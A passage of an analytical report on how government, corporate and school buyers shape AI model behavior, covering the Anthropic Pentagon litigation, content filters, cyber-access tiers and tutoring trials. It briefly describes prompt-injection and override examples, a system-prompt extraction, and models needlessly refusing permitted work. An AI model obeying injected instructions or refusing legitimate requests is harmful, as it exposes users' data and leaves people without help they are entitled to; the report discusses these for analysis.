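The courts reviewed different government actions under differently worded statutes, so the government can comply with both rulings. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may work with Anthropic on their other business.

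The statutes explain only part of the split, and AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* made the same point about the courts' earlier orders. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive and notice from largely the same events. Lin had more reason to infer punishment, because the measures before her included a ban on private business that served no purchasing need. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion that looks much more like an ordinary decision about suppliers.

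The exclusion may have effects beyond its legal scope. The Justice Department told Lin that the § 3252 designation would not even stop contractors from using Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports. A contractor with one large military customer might well stop using Claude altogether rather than maintain two sets of tools.

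### Trained refusals as a supply chain risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters to every frontier developer because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The majority defined manipulation as controlling how the product operates and denial as declining to allow a use, and training a model to refuse fits both definitions.

Suppose an Army laboratory that designs protective suits asks a model how a nerve agent breaks down on fabric, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to avoid chemical weapons. The developer had a good reason for the restriction and disclosed it in its published documents. The refusal would still fall within the majority's definition, which does not depend on motive or secrecy.

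Not every refusal is grounds for exclusion, because the agency head must still find that no milder measure, such as asking the developer for a version suited to the laboratory, is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon considerable deference on such judgments, so a developer can't count on a court to second-guess them.

The government's position in California suggests that signing a contract for any lawful use would not be enough to protect a developer. Its lawyers said their concern about hidden changes to a model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Keeping technical control over a model does not help either. OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the military's system, but on Henderson's account of the majority's rule, it is safe only while the Pentagon considers its restrictions reasonable.

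The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to train fewer refusals into the models they sell to the government, or to let officials test what those models refuse before buying them. It is not evidence that any developer has done either. A developer could also keep its disagreements with the government private, which would leave the public less informed but wouldn't change the model.

### The petition for rehearing and the government's appeal

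On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling.

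The petition was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few such petitions. If the court grants this one, it will ordinarily set aside the September judgment, but the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

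The government appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final decision in August, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight it, but it is unclear whether it has filed a new appeal. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning does not bind the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's decision and the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

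### Is the neutrality rule a product specification?

The neutrality rule concerns what a model says about politics rather than how the buyer may use it. Lin expressly did not rule on Anthropic's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, so her decision offers little guidance on whether a contract may require political neutrality.

The government can make a good case that the rule is a product specification. It applies to models that agencies buy and leaves developers free to sell other models to everyone else. When an agency's chatbot explains a benefits program to the public, it arguably speaks for the agency, which has always controlled the content of its own leaflets. An internal research assistant is less obviously government speech, but the agency, like any buyer, still has an interest in analysis that does not slant the facts. OMB's version of the rule dropped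 the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, so its text no longer singles out one side's ideas.

A developer could argue that choosing a model's values is expression, like editing a magazine. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". The executive order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma, which suggests hostility to one viewpoint. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court let Congress tell an arts agency to consider decency when awarding grants, but said it would face a different case if officials used the grants to penalize disfavored views.

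The developer's argument depends on whether a model's answers count as the developer's speech. *Moody* concerned regulation, not purchasing, and the Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to systems that make their own selections. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Developers also have a reason to be careful with the claim, since a company that calls every answer its own speech may find it harder to avoid responsibility for a defamatory one.

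If the answers or the training choices count as expression, the legality of a requirement probably depends on whether it covers only the copy the agency buys or also the developer's other models. Suppose a developer trains its model to recommend diversity programs whenever someone asks for hiring advice, and an agency wants a hiring assistant without that behavior. The agency could ask for a system prompt that turns off those recommendations in its own copy. That request looks like a specification, even if the agency's motive is political. If the agency instead refused to buy anything until the developer removed the behavior from every model it sells, the demand would resemble the pledge that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013.

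The harder case lies between these two. The agency asks only about its own copy, but the developer retrains the model for all its customers because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two. The requirement has then changed what the public receives, although the government did not demand that. A court would probably uphold the requirement, because the developer had a real choice. The developer would have a better argument if it could show that it could not build or afford a separate version, or that officials knew this and were counting on it.

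The 2013 decision only partly helps here. The government had argued that groups could keep their own views and create separate affiliates to accept the money. The Court found this inadequate because the condition required the recipient itself to profess a belief. The neutrality rule does not require a developer to profess anything, so a developer could more realistically comply through a separate government version than the groups could through affiliates. This argument is weaker where a contract also governs how the developer trains its models, as GSA's reasonable-efforts clause does to a limited extent.

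If a developer lost a sale for rejecting a neutrality clause, the D.C. Circuit's distinction between refusing a term and expressing a view would favor the government. But a court would first have to decide whether the government may demand that clause. The military terms that Anthropic refused did not raise that question, because they concerned how the model could be used, not the political slant of its output.

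A test case may be slow to arrive, because a company with federal contracts has little to gain by suing its customer over a clause that no agency has publicly enforced. The most likely plaintiff is a developer that loses a contract over its model's politics while a rival keeps one with a model that scores worse on even-handedness, such as Grok. The developer could cite the contrast as evidence that neutrality was not the real reason it lost the contract.

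## What companies require of the models they buy

A private company can reject a model for its politics, tone or price without facing the First Amendment limits that bind a government agency. Businesses also supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so developers have good reason to listen to them. Companies want assurance that the seller is secure and handles data lawfully, and they want a model that does its job without refusing needlessly or embarrassing them. One purchasing questionnaire may cover both demands, but they affect very different parts of the product.

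### Assurance and behavior

Most of the assurance that corporate buyers ask for is evidence about the company selling the model. They often request a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether the company's security controls worked over a period of months. Others want certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a similar standard for AI. To certify a company under it, auditors check that the company has a system for assessing and managing its AI's risks. This certification covers the company's processes, so two certified developers could sell models that behave quite differently.

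Buyers in regulated industries have additional requirements. A US hospital that sends patient records to a supplier needs a business associate agreement, in which the supplier accepts duties under the health privacy law HIPAA. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have audit rights and exit plans for their most important technology services. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. It also classifies AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A bank therefore needs much more evidence about a model if it uses the model to score loan applicants than if it uses it to explain opening hours.

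OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the help page for a family of biology models, describes a typical package for institutions: business associate agreements, SOC 2 Type 2, "HIPAA-aligned standards", and no training on enterprise customers' data by default. The last promise affects training only by excluding business conversations. If a developer can't train on a bank's conversations, it probably learns about needless refusals at the bank mainly from complaints.

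| Demand | What it reaches | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit or ISO certificate | The seller's organization | Developer or cloud host |
| No training on the customer's data | Training data for later models | Developer |
| Staying on task | System prompt, and post-training in following it | Operator, relying on the developer |
| Few false statements | Post-training, or the documents a model looks up | Developer and operator |
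| Few needless refusals | Post-training and classifiers | Mostly the developer |
| Nothing embarrassing | Post-training, classifiers and lists of blocked words | Developer, cloud host and operator |
| Stable answers after an update | Which version is on sale, and for how long | Developer |

A company's demand for assurances can still change the answers it gets, because the demand can determine which model it can use. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Terra from its workplace products on December 23, 2026. But customers that require processing in the United Arab Emirates will keep it for now, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's notices. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, does not support processing there.

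Developers have tried to reduce false statements both through training and through the tools they give models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, which guides training, and clarified how a model should handle a question with a false premise. In November it released healthcare configurations of two models, Astra and Sol, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A hospital can check a cited claim, though the model may still summarize the source badly. The healthcare configurations clearly meet a business need, but the August change may not have been a response to business customers, since consumers dislike false answers too.

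### Filters that customers can adjust

Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older "classic" version of its cloud platform Foundry, describes classifiers that run alongside the platform's models. They rate the severity of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in prompts and answers as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block anything rated medium or high.

Every customer can tighten the filters to block low-severity content too, or loosen them to block only high-severity content. Customers can set the filters for prompts and answers separately, and can choose a different configuration for a single request. A publisher of crime novels could allow more violence in its drafts while keeping the strictest setting for hate. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting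 new managed customers.

Other filters address the fear of embarrassment more directly. They can block profanity, known song lyrics or personal information, and one still in preview checks whether the customer's own documents support an answer. Customers must sometimes keep some filters on to remain covered by Microsoft's copyright commitment.

Loosening content filters may not stop a model from refusing harmless requests. In April 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that a model kept refusing such requests for a medical booking service and a job portal, even though he had set the violence and self-harm filters to their loosest level (Mujtaba, 2026, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*). The refusals may have come from the model's training or from a filter he didn't mention changing. A single complaint can't show how common the problem is.

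### Fewer refusals for verified customers

Some companies need help with tasks that developers train their models to refuse for most people. A security team may want to break into its own network to find the weak points before a criminal does. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer fewer refusals to customers who can prove who they are and what they do.

The Blue tier of OpenAI's program, Daybreak, reduces refusals for defensive work such as analyzing malware. The Red tier, for approved organizations that test systems by attacking them, adds models trained specially for security. OpenAI warns customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them. The rules are stricter for the strongest general models. For example, OpenAI relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards only under Red.

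Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work covered | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

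A company's in-house team that applies for Red Team Access must prove that the company has a security program. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report is enough, though buyers normally demand these documents from sellers, not the other way around. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and the company must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

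Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and damage in the physical world, and the usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic warns approved customers that models may still refuse permitted work and classifiers may still block it.

The two kinds of demand can conflict when a bank's security team wants fewer refusals and its privacy officers want the seller to keep none of the bank's data. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse, although organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for internal work. A bank without an exemption has to choose which demand matters more. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention either, so customers have to arrange it separately.

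OpenAI similarly divides access for biology into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Rosalind Research covers frontier biological work. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, and customers need another review to move to Research. Customers may use either tier only for internal work, as with Daybreak. Anthropic allows some services for outside clients after separate approval, but does not yet allow products that let those clients prompt the model themselves.

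### What it took to lower refusals

In August 2026 OpenAI published figures that separate the effect of its classifiers from the effect of training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four versions complied with requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login system:

| Model and access | How it differs | Requests completed |
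|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | General model with system-level guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Same model without those guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Built on GPT-5.6 Sol with further security training | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails raised the rate by only half a percentage point. Almost all the refusals on these requests came from the model itself, and removing them took additional training. The guardrails may matter more for ordinary defensive work, which OpenAI acknowledges they sometimes blocked.

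None of these figures is an over-refusal rate. The test consists of high-risk requests, and a general model should probably refuse most people who ask it to defeat a login system. To measure over-refusal, someone has to decide which requests a model should fulfill and test it on those. The choice of requests also greatly affects the result. Anthropic's newest models in September declined 2.1 percent of requests on its political test, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete 98.5 percent of requests on OpenAI's security test. A company choosing an assistant for its payroll office would learn almost nothing from either number. It would learn more by testing each model on a few hundred of its employees' past questions.

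OpenAI says the increase from 57.3 to 95.0 percent addresses feedback from customers doing security research, who had met "persistent refusals" from the earlier model. This is much better evidence that buyers influence training than anything in the neutrality dispute, because the developer names the complaint, the measurement and the retrained model. But it is still the company's own account, and a complaint is weaker than a contract term. OpenAI also had another motive, since it argues that defenders need strong models before attackers make full use of them. Only approved organizations receive the retrained model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was built on, kept refusing.

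Other evidence also suggests that buyers want fewer unnecessary refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across frontier models. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers "preserve momentum". But OpenAI chose that quotation for its announcement, and security teams encounter refusals far more often than, say, accountants. Customers who are content with a cautious model also have little reason to tell the developer.

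Surveys of purchasers can correct for this only if they are worded carefully. Nearly every purchaser will say that safety is important if asked, and most will say the same of usefulness. A better question would make them choose, for example between a model that wrongly refuses one request in fifty and one that gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand. Hospitals and games studios would probably answer differently, so an average across industries might not reflect what either wants.

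### Notice before a model disappears

Companies test a model before they rely on it, and a new version can make the results out of date. A bank may spend months checking that its assistant describes overdraft fees correctly, and the next model may then describe them differently or decline to discuss them.

Developers publish schedules for withdrawing models, and notice periods vary. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI gave companies that build on its models six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. Companies whose staff use ChatGPT get less time. On November 23, less than six months after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT, according to Releasebot's record. The model will remain available through Daybreak Blue.

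Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. An earlier version, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice and said each model would stay available for at least a year after launch. Business customers may want stability, but that has not stopped Anthropic from offering less of it. The 60-day notice period is still longer than the 15 or 30 days of overlap between models that the GSA seeks for federal agencies in its clause.

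Paying for a customized model doesn't protect a company either. When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers also lose their fine-tuned versions of it and have to repeat the fine-tuning on a successor. Models can also change while they are still on sale. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for companies building on it, to give more natural answers with fewer bullet points. Most users may have welcomed the change, but it might have caused problems for companies whose software relied on a fixed layout.

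### A bank's assistant and three messages

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model. The system prompt limits the assistant to discussing the bank's products and bars it from giving legal advice or recommending other banks. A customer who is three months behind on a loan sends it three messages. The examples in the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) show roughly how the model should respond. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization and honesty, and adjusted some defaults, so details may have changed.

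She first asks the bank's assistant whether she should file for bankruptcy. The bank is allowed to limit how the assistant answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's assistant declines to give sports news, which nobody had explicitly banned, because the request goes against the spirit of its instructions. thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule on regulated advice, such as legal advice, at the developer level, so the operator can change it. A law firm could loosen the rule, and the bank can have the assistant refer her to its hardship team. The bank has a conflict of interest, because bankruptcy could cancel much of what she owes it.

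The bank would find it harder to make the model tell the borrower that she could go to prison for her debts. The bank could override OpenAI's default of truthfulness but not its ban on lawbreaking, and deceiving borrowers about their legal position is generally illegal.

Next she asks about a rival bank's cheaper loan. OpenAI gives an almost identical example in which a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers back to its own products. When a user asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and offer to describe the shop's similar products. The bank can give its assistant the same instructions, so she may never learn from it that the rival's loan would save her money.

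If a customer tells a bank's assistant that she doesn't want to be alive any more, the bank can keep the assistant from acting as a counselor. According to Thezvi, OpenAI's rule on mental health support is at the user level, so an operator can change it. For instance, the bank could ask for a short, kind reply with a crisis line number and a transfer to a trained employee. It can't have the model encourage her to harm herself, because OpenAI's root rules forbid contributing to direct physical harm.

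OpenAI rules out harmful answers more firmly than it guarantees helpful ones. Its promise of easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information applies to ChatGPT and its other consumer products, but not to products that other companies build on its models. The Model Spec has a separate rule about imminent harm that should make the model more likely to help, but a careful bank would still specify in its own instructions how the model should respond in a crisis, and test it.

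If the bank runs the assistant on Microsoft's platform with default settings, the self-harm filter might block her message before it reaches the model, and she could get an error instead of a crisis line's number. The bank could loosen the filter for prompts, keep it strict for answers, and display the number whenever either filter blocks something.

A bank that chose Claude would face a similar gap. Anthropic, with advice from in-house experts, trains Claude to respond appropriately in such conversations, and that training comes with the model. Anthropic has also added a classifier that detects when someone may need professional support, but describes it as a feature of Claude.ai, its consumer product, so the bank might have to build its own.

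### Does business demand make models safer or more obedient?

A company whose assistant gives a dangerous answer may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it has reason to pay for a safer model that gives fewer such answers. Companies also want models that resist manipulation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1, and the assistant should decline. Resisting manipulation also protects users. In another example, a user pastes in an article containing a hidden instruction to search her email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should summarize the article and point out the suspicious instruction without following it.

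To resist instructions from the wrong person, a model has to obey the right one, so the two claims partly describe the same training. The difference between them matters when the operator's interests conflict with the user's. The bank might tell its assistant to recommend an expensive consolidation loan to anyone who mentions debt, and a more obedient model would sell that loan more effectively. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue sales for OpenAI, but a bank's instruction to promote its own loans is an ordinary operator instruction. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the final decision.

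The security programs are evidence that customers want obedient models, though OpenAI attaches conditions. Customers complained about refusals, and OpenAI trained a model that refuses far less. In return it asked for identity checks, approved uses and monitoring, and since September it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. The protection that used to come from the model's refusals now depends partly on keeping out people who would misuse it. This may be a good exchange if defenders find many flaws before attackers do, but it is a bad one if criminals can steal enough accounts or get them by deception. The model's completion rate does not measure how likely either outcome is.

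Business demand is most likely to make a model safer when harm to users would also hurt the buyer. A bank will want its model to respond well to a suicidal customer, because a cruel answer could lead to bad press and a lawsuit, but it has no comparable reason to want customers to get fair answers about bankruptcy.

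## What schools and universities require

Many schools and universities want a model that deliberately holds back answers it could give, because a pupil who asks for an essay and gets a finished one has not practiced writing. A bank counts the same behavior as a defect, because office workers who ask for a report want a finished one.

Education buyers have three separate kinds of requirements. Age-suitability requirements cover whether a child may see or discuss topics such as violence or self-harm. Data-protection requirements cover who may read, keep or train on what pupils type. Teaching requirements cover how the model helps a learner, for example whether it asks for an attempt and gives a hint before giving a solution.

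A product can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose a 13-year-old asks a model to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22, and it replies "*x* = 5". The reply is suitable for her age and exposes none of her data, but it teaches her very little. Another product might coach her through the problem but share the conversation with an advertiser.

Like schools, companies buy content filters and promises about data, but hardly any of them want a model that teaches. A tutor that answers a question with a question declines part of the request, at least for a few minutes, and most customers would call that over-refusal. Developers train general models to finish the task, so a school that wants a tutor has to get that default changed.

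### England's standards for AI in schools

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a list of product safety standards for England, sets out all three requirements in detail. The department first published it in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation on January 19, 2026.

| Section | What the department expects of a product | Does it describe the model's behavior? |
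|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, with settings for age and special needs | Partly; a classifier can do most of it |
| Monitoring | Keep logs, alert staff to possible harm, report how much each pupil uses the product | No |
| Privacy and intellectual property | No training on pupils' data without a lawful basis, or on their work without permission | No |
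| Cognitive development | Hints before solutions, and a full solution only after a real attempt | Yes |
| Emotional and social development | No suggestion of personhood, no personal relationships, time limits that pupils can't bypass | Yes, except the time limits |
| Mental health | Detect distress, direct the pupil to human help, alert the school | Partly |
| Manipulation | No flattery, guilt, false confidence or steering toward paid options | Mostly |

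The section on cognitive development comes closest to a specification for a tutor. By default, a product for pupils should not provide "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples". It should first ask the pupil for a first step or for what she already understands, then offer hints, then more detail. It should also detect when pupils rely on it to think for them, such as by clicking a button to reveal the solution, and report this to teachers.

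The rule on worked examples is open to challenge because education researchers have long found that beginners often learn more from studying a worked example than from struggling with a problem alone. The department allows exceptions in cases "such as the review of prior knowledge", which is more useful to a pupil revising a topic than to one learning it for the first time.

The rules against emotional dependence affect a model's character. Except in role-play for a lesson, the department wants products to avoid the phrase "I think" and names or avatars that suggest a person. Frontier models normally speak in the first person, and Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to have a character. A supplier can ask for impersonal wording in a system prompt, but the model may return to its usual style in a long conversation. The rule against flattery is easier to meet because developers already say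 they want less of it.

The standards are guidance and do not bind sellers by themselves, but some of the laws they cite do, including data protection law, the Equality Act and, for certain services, the Online Safety Act. Those laws mostly concern pupils' data, discrimination and harmful content. The department cites no law that requires a product to give a hint before an answer, so of the three requirements, the one on teaching behavior has the least legal force unless a school writes it into a contract.

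Sellers can declare their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which runs an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Because teachers rather than pupils use the platform, its declaration is little evidence of whether AI tutors comply. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools do not yet meet the new sections. The department is still working out what they mean in practice, and has asked the public for illustrations through the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*.

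Most suppliers to schools build on another company's model. The department acknowledges that some standards have to be met "further up the supply chain", but still holds the supplier responsible for them. The supplier, like a reseller under the GSA clause, can write a system prompt and add filters but can't retrain the model.

### What Estonia and two California buyers obtained

Estonia's national program, AI Leap, requested and obtained different model behavior. In its pilot year, it covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, on a budget of €4 million, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. Teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. From late January 2026, students received a special app built on ChatGPT. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first responds with questions about what the essay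 is for and whether she is short of time. Its answers are short and, except in language lessons, only in Estonian.

Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and to explain their reasoning. The program continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that AI Leap's own staff refine the system instructions. The education ministry, local researchers and OpenAI tailored the app together, and none of them has described retraining the model for it.

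The publicly known terms of Estonia's contracts with OpenAI and Google cover data. The companies may not train their models on student data and must store it in agreed data centers, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Estonia has two of the four conditions for a de facto alignment target, a description of the behavior it wants and a way to measure it. There is no public evidence of the other two, a consequence for OpenAI if the app fails the 19 criteria and a change in training.

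Estonia's control over instructions also has limits. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics analyzed the program and identified 12 risks, which AI Leap lists on its website. One is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by an outside provider will convey values that conflict with Estonia's. The psychologists' criteria cover tutoring, while OpenAI's training shapes how the model discusses history, religion or politics.

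Estonia and England take opposite approaches to monitoring students' chats with AI. Estonian law treats the chats as private correspondence. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, told Thian that teachers can't read them without the student's consent, even if she has written something worrying. The app can recognize warning signs and direct her to Estonian support services. In England, the Department for Education expects a product to alert the school's safeguarding lead to such signs. A developer could sell both countries the same model but would need different software around it.

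California State University bought something much closer to a standard product. It paid OpenAI $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu under a no-bid contract (Michigan Public, *This big university system is embracing AI*, 2026). In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year. The agreement covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees (Local News Matters, 2026), so the price is about $24 per person per year. About 47 percent of those covered had activated their accounts (Torres, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*, 2026).

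ChatGPT Edu has higher message limits and better security than the consumer product, and professors who supported the deal mainly cited privacy and equal access for students. Opponents petitioned in January to cancel it because the product was "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". None of the reported terms covers how the model teaches. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* describes professors who feared cheating and went back to handwritten tests in class, which suggests they did not expect the software to withhold answers.

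The University of California, Davis, renewed ChatGPT Edu for its faculty and staff on similar terms. *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists changes that include a 40 percent price cut, to $144 a year, daily usage limits, and a weekly allotment of credits. Through its program for national governments, OpenAI promises tools ["tailored to teaching and learning"], but tailoring like Estonia's also requires psychologists and researchers, whom few buyers can spare.

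### Learning modes

Buyers who can't build their own app can use the learning modes that developers now include in their products. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes. It runs on system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. OpenAI chose instructions over training because it could revise them quickly, and it accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes". It planned to train the behavior into its main models later, but in March 2026 it still described study mode as running on instructions. On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be the full text of the instructions, with the same result from several attempts (Willison, 2025).

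Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in its product for universities in April 2025, and opened it to all users that August. Users select it as a style, which adds instructions to the conversation. Google has relied more on training. It fine-tuned a model called LearnLM for teaching, announced in May 2025 that it was building LearnLM into Gemini 2.5, and added a Guided Learning mode to the Gemini app that summer.

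Students can generally turn these study modes off. OpenAI advertises that users can switch ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation. California State University, Northridge tells students to select "Study and learn" under "Tools", so they get ordinary ChatGPT unless they turn the mode on. This falls short of England's standards, which call for friction or a teacher's approval before a pupil can switch to a mode that gives full solutions more readily.

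It is unclear who asked for learning modes. OpenAI cites the wide use of ChatGPT for homework and says it built study mode with college students in mind. Consumers got it on July 29, 2025, several weeks before ChatGPT Edu customers. If California State's contract, signed six months earlier, had been the main reason for the feature, OpenAI would more likely have started with its education customers. Anthropic released its learning mode to universities first, so their wishes probably mattered more in its case.

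Instructions to withhold answers do not always work. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined an AI tutor for cybersecurity students that was instructed to use the Socratic method, leading students to answers through questions. In 14.5 percent of 379 sampled conversations, the tutor's last reply gave away a solution. Similar questions sometimes got a hint and sometimes the solution. A school that wanted something more reliable would need either a second program to check each reply or a model trained to teach.

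### What the trials found

The early reference point is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experiment at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

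During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had one. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm, but pupils who had used it scored only about the same as those who had practised without AI.

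Newer trials have mostly found gains. Google's LearnLM team ran two with partners and reported them in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) and *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). *One Click Away* covers the nonprofit Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach rather than give answers. OpenAI tested its study mode and published early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). In the largest trial, instructors designed their own tools (Li, Bray and colleagues, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

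The table gives several results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Tool | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, working with human tutors | 165 in five UK secondary schools | Human tutors alone | 66.2% against 60.7% success on new problems |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | 1,763 in Sierra Leone, over eight weeks | Classes not assigned Gemini | +0.258 SD in math |
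| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | 18 Tennessee middle schools, over two years | Remedial sessions, some with other software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |
| ChatGPT study mode | More than 300 college students | Web search and YouTube, without AI | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear effect in neuroscience |
| Instructors' own tools | 7,200 at 19 universities | Classes that adopted the tools a term later | +0.26 to 0.32 SD on exams |

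None of these newer trials compared a coaching tutor with the same model giving direct answers, as the Turkish experiment did. They are good evidence that AI can help students learn in a well-planned course, but weaker evidence that it helps because it withholds answers. Most instructors in the 19-university trial made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer, but they also built simulations, role-plays and practice exams. Li and colleagues could not tell which designs worked. One instructor changed a chatbot's prompt several times, "but it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

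Some of the gains may come from practice rather than from AI. In the Khanmigo trial, the estimated gain from a full year of active use was 0.14 SD. According to Khan Academy, the researchers note that experiments with math practice software have found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The setting matters too. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that students sought understanding rather than direct answers in over 90 percent of conversations. Those students were in class with a teacher, and might behave differently at home with homework due.

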